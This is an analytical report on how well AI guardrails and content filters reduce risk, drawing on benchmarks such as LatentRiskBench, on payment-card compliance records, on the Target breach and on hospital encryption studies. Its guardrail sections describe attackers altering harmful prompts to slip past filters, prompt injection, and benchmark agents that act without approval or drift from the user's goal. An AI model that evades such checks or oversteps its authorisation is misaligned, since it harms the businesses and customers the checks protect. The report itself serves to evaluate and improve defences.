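Fixed test sets also overstate protection against people who adapt to the filters. Kang and colleagues altered harmful items that five leading filters had all caught, and the filters then missed between 20% and 93% of them.

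### Who builds the test

Vendors publish many of the available comparisons. Kumar and colleagues, who work for Enkrypt AI, compared their employer's filter with Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI's moderation service and others. Azure had a perfect F1 score of 1 on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, but caught almost nothing in one set of attacks, where it scored 0.010. Bedrock did well on most attacks but scored 0.112 on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, where Enkrypt's filter scored 0.993.

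Enkrypt's widest lead in detecting attacks was on a set of very long prompts that its own team had assembled, where it scored a perfect 1.000 and the next best system scored 0.840. A company that worries about long prompts will build both a filter that handles them and a test that includes them, so this needn't involve cheating. But the result matters very little to a buyer whose customers write two-line emails. The paper's general conclusion, that every filter compromises on detection, false alarms or speed, still matches the results of tests by people who have nothing to sell.

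Other vendors' figures need similar care. *Gate AI* (2026) scores its own system and tells readers to treat the result as an upper bound. It also makes the fair criticism that a widely cited figure for Lakera, a competitor, came from Lakera's internal benchmark, after Lakera had tuned the filter for individual customers.

Headline figures can be misleading even when no vendor is involved. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a university-built filter designed to stop employees from pasting secrets into chatbots, and its introduction reports a false positive rate below 12%. On the paper's test of invented business scenarios, which is the closest of its tests to a deployer's situation, the rate was 78.6%. The published percentages correspond to the filter catching 15 of 22 leaks and wrongly flagging 22 of 28 harmless prompts. A simple pattern matcher also caught 15 leaks but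 wrongly flagged only 14 harmless prompts, and a list of forbidden keywords caught all 22 leaks with the same number of false alarms.

Even careful independent testers can favour a product by accident. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write some of their harmful test items, and in the first run another Mistral model scored 97%, well ahead of every other system. They suspected that it was detecting the first model's writing style. After they paraphrased the machine-written items, its score fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much.

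### When the last step looks harmless

The tests so far have a filter judge whether a piece of text is harmful. An agent can also do damage through a final action that looks routine. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of workflows that end in exactly the same action.

In one pair of workflows, an agent uses the same command to send a customer a copy of an order notification. In the harmless workflow, the contact details belong to the person who placed the order, but in the harmful one, an earlier step attached someone else's details. The retailer's assistant could easily make this mistake because its database lookup matches on surnames.

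The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, with 25 in each of four groups:

- **Accumulation.** Ordinary facts become sensitive once the agent combines them.
- **Destination.** The content is fine for one recipient but not for another.
- **Authorisation.** The action needs an approval that nobody gave.
- **Goal shift.** The agent has drifted from what the user asked it to do, for example by changing a shop's settings when the user wanted a new banner.

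For comparison, they added 30 short tasks with visible risks and 24 tasks in which the final action alone reveals the violation.

Their main measure is residual risk. For a guardrail g and a set D of risky workflows,

RR(g) = (workflows in D that still violate policy after g has acted) ÷ (all workflows in D).

A value of 0 means the guardrail stopped every violation, and 1 means it stopped none.

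A second measure, state-reconstruction gain, captures how much a checker learns from the agent's earlier steps:

SRG = D_state − D_action.

On the 100 harmful workflows, a checker that received only the final action had a detection rate of 0.09 (D_action). The rate was 0.96 (D_state) for a checker that first worked out the relevant facts, such as what a draft now contained, who would receive it and whether anyone had approved it.

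The third measure, constant-action specificity, is the share of harmless twins that the checker allows. It is needed because a checker could achieve a high detection rate by blocking every attempt to send anything. The main checker scored 0.94 on this measure.

The researchers then measured the residual risk that different guardrails leave.

| Guardrail | Short tasks, visible risk | Final action reveals the risk | Risk depends on earlier steps |
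|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose content classifier | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fixed rules applied to each step | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Fixed rules applied to the whole history | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A language model that judges the current action | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| GuardAgent, which reasons over the whole course of action | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

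Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the violations that depended on earlier steps. GuardAgent, a research system in which a second agent checks the first, stopped 61% of them. Fixed rules that covered the whole history stopped only 8%, so access to the history isn't enough by itself. The guardrail also has to infer how the earlier steps bear on the next action.

Better checking was slower and more expensive. GuardAgent took about half a second per action at an estimated $0.0032, while Llama Guard took a tenth of a second at $0.0002. At a million actions a day, GuardAgent would cost $3,200 a day and Llama Guard $200. GuardAgent also let 94% of harmless tasks finish, compared with 99% for Llama Guard. The paper describes false positives on the harmless twins as low but doesn't list them for each guardrail.

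The 1.00 for Llama Guard is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers deliberately wrote final actions that reveal nothing, and they included Llama Guard as a borderline case because it judges content. The test shows that such a filter can't catch these failures, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. A language model also decided which violations remained, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human reviewers. The paper's combined scores also understate residual risk. Weighting each group by its number of tasks gives GuardAgent an overall residual risk of about 0.30, compared with the published 0.20.

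Cong and colleagues applied the same checks to four weeks of records from an online retailer's marketing agent. The agent completed 92% of its tasks and only 8% of outcomes broke a policy, yet residual risk was 0.61. An email draft that contained internal prices counted as a remaining risk before anyone sent it, while the outcome figures counted only harm that had already happened. The checker wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Because it ran on past records and blocked nothing, the test shows what a dashboard of outcomes can miss, but doesn't measure how much harm a guardrail would have prevented.

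A checker of this kind also needs information that no vendor can supply: which approvals exist, which data is confidential and which recipients are allowed. If the retailer has never written this down, the checker has nothing to compare the action with.

### One million requests a day

A filter with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile requests are usually rare. Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter detects 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day the filter catches 90 hostile requests and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is hostile.

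Reading every alarm at two minutes each would take 336 hours of work a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If the filter blocks requests without anyone reading the alarms, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 ordinary customers a day.

If the company raises the threshold, detection might fall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.05%. The filter would then raise about 570 alarms, which take 19 hours to read, and miss 30 attacks instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of a missed attack and of a blocked customer. The vendor knows neither figure, so someone inside the company has to set the threshold. Someone also has to read the alarms.

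Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Stefan Axelsson wrote about it for intrusion detection in 2000, and Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic called their 2022 study of security analysts *99% False Positives*. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites both and covers how exceptions added to stop false alarms pile up in detection rules.

Benchmarks rarely contain enough harmless items to measure a low false positive rate precisely. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless samples, but a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would also raise none in a random sample of 300 about one time in 20. With a million harmless requests a day, that filter would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

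Benchmarks also tend to contain a far higher share of hostile items than real traffic does. *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for misbehaving agents, calculates what share of alarms are real when 8.1% of cases are bad. The best detector catches 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others, so 60% of its alarms are real. If only one case in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real.

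Results from live use can be better than this, partly because some problems are common. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for AI agents inside a large organisation, with two automated stages before human review. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real threats, most often exposed credentials, and 49% to be false. The other 17% were genuine detections of harmless activity, mainly by the organisation's own security testers.

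Using a second model to filter alarms can remove false positives, but it can also discard real attacks. In the contract test, passing a cheap model's alarms to a stronger one eliminated the false positives without losing any real detections. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reported a worse result with general security alerts. Its model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Of 39 attacks that the system had detected, between 12 and 17 disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. A company that automates this step still needs someone to check a sample of the alerts the model closes.

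### From items caught to losses avoided

A filter's accuracy on a test is not the same as how much it reduces risk, because a test usually counts every harmful item equally, while a company's losses can be very unequal. Suppose the retailer receives 100 hostile emails, of which 90 would cost it $10 each and 10 would cost $1,000 each. A filter that catches only the 90 $10 emails has a detection rate of 90%, but it prevents $900 of $10,900 in losses, or about 8%. A filter that catches only five of the $1,000 emails has a detection rate of 5%, but it prevents $5,000 in losses, more than five times as much.

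Tests also credit filters for blocking attempts that would have failed anyway. Waibl and colleagues count a flagged attempt to get round a model's rules as a detection whether or not the attempt works on any particular model, which is reasonable for comparing filters. But if the retailer's model already refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, the filter can prevent harm only in the other five, and it might flag 90 of the 100 while missing all five.

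The direct way to measure risk reduction is to compare losses in a live service with and without the filter. No published study appears to do this for AI guardrails. The available reports from live use give other figures. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which covers only openly malicious users and off-topic requests, reports that its filter wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of requests and wrongly allowed fewer than 2%. It describes running the filter as a continuous job of monitoring, evaluation and feedback.

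*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), an account of the security vendor Sangfor's guardrail, reports that 15 kinds of threat required an update between April and June 2026. Sangfor's automated process resolved 14, and its staff took over the other. Staff had previously handled three or four a month by hand, so customers benefit from a specialist's upkeep. But each update studied followed a threat that had already got past the live filter, and the paper doesn't report how much customers lost through these misses or before they had a filter.

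A deployer could run the missing experiment with existing features. It could set the filter to block for a random half of its customers and only record for the other half, then compare fraud, complaints and lost sales after three months. Most companies would need a lot of traffic to get a clear answer about rare attacks, and some would reasonably refuse to leave half their customers without blocking. The experiment seems quite feasible for abusive language or pasted card numbers, which are common and rarely catastrophic.

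### How much risk a filter removes

If nothing else changes, a well-chosen filter probably removes most of the risk from openly abusive text and plainly harmful requests. In independent tests, filters detected about 70% to 98% of this material, but the service with the highest rate also raised very many false alarms, so around 90% is a more realistic best case. Evidence is limited for personal data with a recognisable format. In one of the invented data sets that Desai and colleagues used, simple pattern matching caught 67% of leaks with no false alarms.

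Results for prompt injection range from below 25% to 96%, depending on the documents, which is too wide a range to plan with. Filters that check only text remove little of the risk from wrong business information or unauthorised promises unless someone gives them the correct policy. They can remove almost none of the risk that depends on an agent's earlier steps. Systems that reason over those steps might remove more than half of that risk, but this estimate comes from a single benchmark.

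The 70% reduction in the invented example is therefore plausible for some companies and high for others. Suppose half of the first company's filterable losses come from abuse, which the filter cuts by 90%, and half from injected instructions, which it cuts by 25%. The filter then cuts filterable losses by about 58% overall, and total losses after the purchase are 33 instead of 29. The filter's benefit would be gone once in-house work fell from removing 50% of losses to removing about 24%, instead of 14%.

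To find its own figure, the retailer would have to write realistic hostile emails, based on its own orders and refund rules, and send them through the filter. Just reading a sample of its mail wouldn't be enough, because if one email in 10,000 is hostile, a reader would go through about 10,000 to find a single example.

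## Payment-card compliance and breach records

Tests of a filter don't measure how the company running it behaves. The payment-card industry's records are a good source of evidence on what companies do with security controls once they have them. The industry has required merchants to prove their security since 2004, and it has sent investigators to many of the thefts that happened anyway. These records cover much more than purchased filters, so they can't settle whether buying a guardrail displaces in-house work. They show which security work companies tend to keep up after passing a check and which they tend to neglect.

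### How the card industry enforces its rules

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and a council founded by the card brands took over in 2006. The 12 requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, stored card data, encryption in transit, malicious software, patching and secure programming, access by business need, user accounts, physical access, logging and monitoring, regular testing, and security policy. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* counts 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures in version 3.2.1, which applied from 2019 to March 2024.

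A company can buy some of what the payment-card standard requires, such as antivirus software. But the standard also requires setting permissions, testing, reading logs and planning for incidents, which make up most of what counts as in-house safety effort.

Card brands require evidence of compliance from banks, and the bank that handles a merchant's payments requires it from the merchant. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) summarises how much evidence a merchant needs. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year must have an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor from a firm approved by the council. One with between one and six million may need an audit too. Smaller merchants, which are the majority, are not audited but fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly remote scan by an approved vendor.

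The council approves the assessors and scanning vendors, but the merchant chooses one and pays the bill.

If the retailer with the refund assistant took 500,000 card payments a year, it would prove its security with a form completed by its own staff and four automated scans of its website, and nobody from outside would look at the payment tool.

### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon, the American telecoms company, also sells PCI DSS assessments and investigates card thefts. Its reports give the share of assessed companies that had every control in place.

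| Year | Fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2013 | 20.0% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

These figures come from interim assessments, done some months before the annual one. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the series measures how many had kept their controls in place since then. The early dates may be off by a year, since *PCI-DSS Compliance Declining, Verizon Reports* (Kerner, 2018) dates the 11.1% figure to 2013.

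Assessors have since moved to version 4.0 of the standard, so the 14.3% for 2023 is the latest comparable figure, but it is shaky. The published percentages fit a sample of 63 companies, 9 of them fully compliant, which is so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 25%. Verizon also suggests that preparing for version 4.0 took time that companies would otherwise have spent maintaining their existing controls.

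Full compliance is also a harsh measure. The average company was missing 4.5% of its controls in 2023, down from 5.8% in 2016, even though the share of companies that fully complied was nearly four times as large in 2016. The two measures can diverge because a small change in diligence can produce a large change in the share that fully complies. If each of 252 requirements independently had a 99% chance of being in place, only 8% of companies would have all of them, compared with 78% if the chance were 99.9%. Real lapses aren't independent, since a badly run company tends to have many at once, but the effect can still be large.

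### No compliant victims

Verizon investigated nearly 300 card-data breaches between 2010 and 2016, and its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the breached companies was fully compliant at the time. By September 2018, according to Kerner, Verizon was making the same claim for 14 years of breaches.

Luck can't explain this. If victims were a random selection of companies, and only 11.1% of companies complied, as in the worst year of the series, the chance of finding no compliant company among 300 would be

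(1 − 0.111)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or about one in two thousand trillion. For a result of zero to have even a 5% chance, the compliance rate among companies like the victims would have to be about 1%.

The PCI DSS compliance rate averaged about 34% from 2012 to 2016. If that rate held for companies in general, but at most 1% of breached companies complied, a non-compliant company was at least 50 times as likely to be breached as a compliant one. Few safety measures of any kind work that well, so there is good reason to look for explanations other than the standard's effectiveness.

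Compliance surely prevents some breaches. A shop that has deleted its stored card numbers can't lose them from storage, and a thief who gets into one part of a well-divided network can't easily reach the tills. But investigators also look much harder than assessors do. An ordinary assessment typically lasts a week or two, and Verizon concedes that passing means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance in that time. A forensic investigator starts from a known theft and traces the thief's path backwards, usually finding an unpatched server, a shared password or an unread log, each of which breaks a requirement. It is hard to imagine a large theft of card data in which none of the 252 requirements was broken. Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* states the finding more carefully than the 2017 summary did, saying that no victim "was found to be in full compliance" in a later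 Verizon inquiry.

The breach victims also differ from the companies used to calculate the compliance rates. Verizon (2015) describes its assessment clients as Fortune 500 and large multinational firms. Retailers make up the largest share of the breach caseload, and Verizon (2019) adds that these are mostly online retailers. Many online shops are small and assess themselves, so their compliance rate could be far below 11% and the series would not show it.

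Companies also know when an assessor is coming. Firstpost's *80% of global retailers fall short on card data security compliance*, an account of the 2015 report, notes that most companies tend to upgrade their security only as the annual check approaches. Thieves can attack at any time, and because a single lapse makes the whole company non-compliant, the compliance rate must be lower on an ordinary day than on the day of a visit, though nobody knows by how much.

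Some invented figures show how these explanations could add up even if compliance did nothing to prevent breaches. At a scheduled check, 34% of large companies comply, but in this example only 12% of smaller online shops would. If two thirds of those shops have let something slip by an ordinary day, 4% still comply, and if an investigator finds a fault in three quarters of the remainder, 1% are left. None of these steps is extreme. At 1%, a run of 300 victims with no compliant company among them would happen about one time in 20, and at half a percent, more than one time in five.

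So the finding can't show how much compliance protects against breaches. In a fair test, the same investigators would visit a matched set of companies that had not suffered a breach, unannounced, and examine them just as closely without knowing which group each company belonged to. If none of the victims were fully compliant, finding that 10% of the other companies were would be strong evidence that compliance protects, while finding 1% would be almost no evidence.

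The PCI Council's position makes the claim even harder to test. Interviewed in *Council CTO on Verizon’s Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), the council's chief technology officer, Troy Leach, responded to the finding by saying that security "can't start and end with compliance". He explained that an assessment confirms a company's defences only at the time it is done, and that some breaches begin in systems nobody assessed, such as a forgotten wireless network. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that a breach never counts against the standard. If a certified company loses card data, either it had lapsed since the assessment or the assessor had looked at the wrong systems, and both explanations offer little reassurance to a bank that accepts the certificate as proof of security.

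Verizon also has money at stake. Its *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024) advertises more than 100 PCI assessors and describes the company as, to its knowledge, the longest-running global provider of PCI consulting and assessment. A finding that every victim had lapsed encourages companies to buy assessments, and a finding that most companies lapse within a year encourages them to buy help between assessments. Verizon admits that its data are a sample in which "bias undoubtedly exists". The numbers may still be accurate, but readers outside the company can't check how investigators decided that each victim had failed.

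### Which requirements lapse

Comparing compliance with single requirements avoids the problem that one small fault makes a whole company noncompliant. Verizon reports that 80.1% of the breach victims it investigated between 2010 and 2016 did not meet the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of the companies assessed in 2016. The difference is larger for logging and monitoring. A Verizon manager told Kerner in 2018 that only 8.4% of victims tracked and monitored access as required. Among the companies assessed in 2016, 83.5% did.

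Hindsight and differences between companies will have widened both gaps. Effective monitoring may also help explain the monitoring figure. A company that watches its logs may catch an intruder within an hour, lose no cards and never need a forensic investigator, so it would be missing from the list of victims.

Companies that pass an assessment also fall out of compliance. Verizon reported in 2015 that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. It also reported that nearly 80% failed their interim assessment, which doesn't quite match the first figure, and the announcement doesn't explain the difference. By 2017, Verizon reported that nearly half of companies fell out of compliance within a year.

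Compliance has held up better for some requirements than for others. The table shows the share of assessed companies that met each requirement in 2016 and 2023, starting with the requirements where compliance held up best.

| Requirement | 2016 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt card data in transit | 86.3% | 90.5% | +4.2 |
| Restrict physical access | 84.9% | 85.7% | +0.8 |
| Protect stored card data | 77.0% | 74.6% | −2.4 |
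| Maintain firewalls | 79.1% | 74.6% | −4.5 |
| Restrict access by business need | 93.5% | 87.3% | −6.2 |
| Protect against malicious software | 92.1% | 79.4% | −12.7 |
| Maintain security policies | 77.7% | 63.5% | −14.2 |
| Apply secure settings | 81.3% | 58.7% | −22.6 |
| Log and monitor access | 83.5% | 60.3% | −23.2 |
| Test security regularly | 71.9% | 47.6% | −24.3 |
| Patch and write secure software | 77.7% | 52.4% | −25.3 |
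| Identify and authenticate users | 83.5% | 57.1% | −26.4 |

The five requirements at the bottom largely involve recurring work: checking the settings on new machines, reading logs, running tests, installing patches and closing the accounts of people who have left. Encryption and locked doors mostly keep working once a company has installed them. Firewall rules and access lists are partial exceptions, because they also need regular review but compliance with them stayed fairly high.

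The individual checks that companies failed most often in 2023 fit the same pattern. Verizon reports that 38.5% of companies failed the check on vulnerability scans, 27.7% lacked a proper inventory of the systems within the standard's scope, 24.6% had fallen behind on patches, and 15.4% had no adequate list of their outside service providers. A company that lacks both the inventory and the provider list can hardly begin threat modelling, because it doesn't know what systems it has or who else can reach them.

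Antivirus software is the item in the table most like a purchased guardrail. In both years, companies complied with the antivirus requirement much better than with the testing requirement. The common failure was in upkeep of software they already had, with 15.4% not maintaining it periodically.

Continuous in-house work therefore seems to be what decays, but the comparison has weaknesses. Verizon alone supplied the 2016 data, while six assessment firms supplied the 2023 data, and the samples are small enough that the modest changes in the upper half of the table could be chance. The drops of more than 20 points are too large to be chance, but a different mix of companies could account for some of them. Failures in repeated tasks are also easier to see. A missing quarterly scan leaves a gap in a dated series of reports, whereas assessors may miss a poorly chosen encryption setting for years.

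The figures also don't show why the work decays. Verizon blames a "fire and forget" approach, in which companies install controls to satisfy the standard and never evaluate them. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak*, Verizon's Chris Novak points to a lack of in-house skill and experience. Staff turnover and tight budgets would produce the same numbers. These records can't link the decline to displacement because they don't follow any company from before a purchase to after it.

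### Target, 2013

The retail chain Target had passed its payment-card assessment, bought good detection software and employed people to watch it, but still lost 40 million customers' card details. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it before Target had finished its own forensic investigation, using press reports, expert analyses and Target's testimony, so some details may be wrong.

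In September 2013, an outside assessor found that the part of Target's network that handled card data complied with PCI DSS. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, later told senators that this meant meeting about 300 requirements. The company also had malware detection software from FireEye, antivirus software from Symantec, and a security operations centre to review what they found.

The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November using login details they had stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor that had remote access to it for billing and project management. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time. The attackers tested their card-stealing program on a few tills from 15 November and had it on most tills by 30 November.

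Around 28 November, Symantec's software detected malicious behaviour on one of Target's servers. On 30 November, FireEye's software raised urgent alerts as the attackers installed a second program there to send out the stolen data. It raised more on 2 December, when the attackers updated that program. The first data left the network that day, two days after FireEye's first alerts. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December and removed most of the malware on 15 December. Besides the card details, the attackers took personal information on up to 70 million people.

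Accounts differ on what the security team did with the alerts. The committee's staff, relying on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, wrote that the team did not react. Mulligan testified, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and that Target was now asking "hard questions" about their judgement. Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many. The same problem arises in the example of a million requests a day, at a thousandth of the scale.

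The evidence doesn't show that Target stopped thinking about security once it bought FireEye's software, as people often claim. Target had a staffed operations centre, and nothing in the record suggests that it would have employed more or better people without the software. The case does show that a working detector does little good if nobody acts on its findings. Automatically deleting suspected malware might have stopped the theft, but a false alarm could then have removed a legitimate program during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Someone at Target had to weigh those risks, because FireEye couldn't do it for them.

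The certificate covered only the part of the network that handled cards, but the attackers probably came in through a billing system for suppliers. An assessor could therefore have examined every system the certificate covered correctly and still missed their route. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. The billing system wasn't technically part of that network, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof. The attackers somehow got from the billing system into the payment network.

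At the same Senate hearing, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, said Visa had yet to see a breach at a company that was fully compliant at the time. If that included Target, then Target either fell out of compliance within about two months of being certified or was not compliant when certified.

### Six scanning services and a shop full of holes

Apparently, companies can easily get PCI certificates they don't deserve. Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop that they could fill with security flaws, then hired six commercial PCI scanning services to check it. The services cost between $250 and $2,995 a year.

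The shop could contain 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner was supposed to detect. Fourteen concerned the network, such as default passwords or customer logins sent without encryption. Seven concerned the server's software and settings. Eight were programming errors in the shop itself, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker read data such as the customer table by typing database commands into an ordinary form. The last six concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords. No remote scan can detect those, so the standard covers them in the merchant's questionnaire instead.

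All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None of the council-approved services detected SQL injection or two other common programming errors. The official guidelines require automatic failure for certain faults, such as a database that anyone on the internet can connect to, but some services found such a fault and still issued the certificate. According to the researchers, at least five of the six broke the council's scanning guidelines.

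Weak technology explains part of this, since the researchers also tried four general-purpose web scanners, and those missed most of the same programming errors. But weak technology doesn't explain why a service would find a disqualifying fault and pass the shop anyway.

The team then built a lightweight scanner that could check real shops without disrupting them, and ran it on 1,203 e-commerce sites. Of these, 94% had at least one violation, and 86% had one serious enough that the site should have failed. The scan can't distinguish flaws a certifier overlooked from those that appeared after the last certificate. It also didn't cover on-site audits, which the researchers had no way to test, so large merchants may get better scrutiny than these results suggest.

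These results also bear on the 300 breaches. If only 14% of ordinary online shops were free of disqualifying faults visible from outside, the share that met all 12 requirements, including those no outsider can check, must have been lower. A compliance rate of 1% or 2% therefore seems plausible for the kind of shop that loses card data.

### Why certifiers pass weak systems

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains certification failures partly by who pays for the testing. The paper covers payment devices, such as card terminals, rather than PCI DSS itself, but the arrangement is similar. The manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to test its device, so it has good reason to prefer a lenient one. Government bodies license the laboratories and can withdraw a licence, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had. Laboratories with high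 standards complained of losing business.

Merchants who buy a PCI scan have the same incentive. A merchant usually wants a certificate to keep its bank account, so a vendor that fails merchants' scans is less attractive than one that passes them. The council can in principle remove a bad scanning vendor from its approved list, but Rahaman and colleagues' results suggest that this threat had not been enough to prevent lax scanning.

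The Ingenico i3300, a card terminal, was advertised as having passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for security products. A thief could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire inside and record customers' PINs. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had tested the terminal or get the report. The government body that should have reviewed the laboratory's work had never been involved.

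Honest and rigorous testing can fail too, if it covers only part of a system. IBM's 4758 was a tamper-proof device that banks used to guard encryption keys, and its hardware earned the highest grade available under a US government standard. The evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how the device used the keys, and that software had a subtle flaw. The device used strong 112-bit keys, each made of two 56-bit halves, and would also generate weak 56-bit keys for older systems. An attacker could have it generate two weak keys and find each by trying every possibility, which took about two days in 2001. The software then let the attacker join the two into a strong key. The device would export the bank's other strong keys encrypted under this new key, and the attacker, who knew both halves, could decrypt them all without breaching the certified hardware.

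Murdoch and colleagues explain both kinds of failure using a distinction from a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. Design certification establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended, while installation certification establishes that they are present and working in a particular organisation and that the organisation's procedures and staff support them. Modern schemes certify designs thoroughly but give installation little attention.

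### From card data to guardrails

That distinction applies to guardrails almost unchanged. A benchmark score is a kind of design certification. It may establish that a filter catches 90% of hostile emails, but not that the retailer has connected it to the inbox, set it to block, and assigned someone to read its alerts. A product directory or vendor's certificate can't establish whether these steps have been taken either, because the answer differs for every buyer and may change with the next software release.

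Some of these incentives also apply to guardrails. A deployer that buys one to satisfy a customer or an insurer has little reason to prefer a product that flags possible problems with its payment tool. But guardrails do not yet have an equivalent of the approved scanning vendor, which issues a quarterly certificate for the merchant's bank. How much these incentives matter will depend on whether auditors accept a guardrail as evidence of safety.

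The compliance rates don't carry over to guardrails, because PCI DSS is a broad, mandatory standard and a guardrail is one optional control. To stay compliant, a company has to test its systems, review access and read its logs, which is the same work that buying a guardrail might displace. The company's bank requires this work, whereas a guardrail buyer who never tests anything has usually broken no rule and faces no assessment. In-house work around guardrails could therefore decline faster than in the card industry. It could also decline more slowly, because companies that buy protection voluntarily may care more about security than those required to buy it. Hospitals, which have also faced compliance pressure, provide some evidence on this.

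Requirement 6.6 of PCI DSS bears much more directly on displacement than any of the compliance rates. It obliged companies to assess their public websites for vulnerabilities, but the compliance calendar in Verizon's 2017 summary marks this task as not applicable to a company with a web application firewall. Such a firewall screens traffic on its way to a website and blocks what looks like an attack, which makes it a fairly close precursor of the AI guardrail. The rule therefore allowed companies to replace some of their testing with a purchased filter, though they still had to carry out the separate penetration tests under Requirement 11.

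A company that took this option could have complied fully while doing less of its own work, and compliance figures would not show the reduction. Verizon's published figures don't separate companies that bought the firewall from those that kept assessing their sites. Comparing breaches in the two groups would have been informative if the groups were otherwise similar.

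## Hospital studies of purchased security technology

Research on US hospitals can use a yearly record of which security products each hospital had, which the card industry's published figures lack. HIMSS, a health technology association, surveys hospitals about their software, and volunteers and advocacy groups have collected reports of lost patient data since 2005. Researchers can therefore compare how often a hospital lost data before and after it bought a product.

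These hospital studies are the closest statistical evidence on whether buying a security control changes what else an organisation does, but none measured in-house effort, such as staff hours or permission reviews, before and after a purchase. The researchers counted breaches and inferred the hospitals' behaviour from the counts.

### Encryption and lost laptops

In August 2006, a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's car. The laptop held the names, Social Security numbers and care details of 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

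*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) covers 4,325 hospitals between 2005 and 2008. By the end of that period, 57% of them used encryption software. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a data breach that became public, or about 330 cases over the whole period. Hospitals with encryption had more public breaches than hospitals without it, although the size of the difference depends on the method.

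| Comparison | Extra chance of a public breach each year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hospitals with and without encryption, allowing for state and year | 1.2 |
| Also allowing for size, pay, patient numbers and insurance contracts | 0.6 |
| Also allowing for six other software systems | 0.4 |
| Each hospital compared with itself over time | 1.7 |
| Encryption prompted by state law | 1.5 |
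| The same, without cases found through official records | 1.2 |

The drop from 1.2 to 0.4 in the first three rows is a selection effect. Hospitals that bought encryption tended to be larger and to keep more of their records on computers, and such differences accounted for two thirds of the original 1.2. If Miller and Tucker could have measured more of these differences, the remaining 0.4 might have shrunk too.

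Comparing each hospital with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between hospitals, and gives a larger estimate of 1.7. But the researchers warn that four years of data are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison also can't remove the effect of other changes made around the time of the purchase. A hospital that moves its paper files onto computers may well buy encryption as part of the same project, and it then has far more data to lose. Miller and Tucker found that software for combining a patient's scattered records was associated with more breaches, which fits this explanation.

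Miller and Tucker's best attempt to separate cause from selection uses state law. Most states had begun to require companies to tell customers about a breach, and many made a blanket exception for encrypted data. The exception gave hospitals in those states a reason to buy encryption that was unrelated to how careful they were. Adoption rose from 38% to 52% in states whose laws had the exception, but only from 50% to 54% in states whose laws did not. Using the exception as an instrument, the economists' term for this kind of outside influence, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a public breach by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.9.

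That interval is less reassuring than it looks. Hospitals covered by the exception supplied 39% of the data, or about 6,700 yearly records. If the exception led an extra 11% of them to use encryption, as the model estimates, and each of those had a 1.5-point higher risk, the exception produced about 11 extra breaches in four years. A few missing laptops or one journalist's persistent reporting could change that number considerably. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about the statistical shape of the data, not just on the law.

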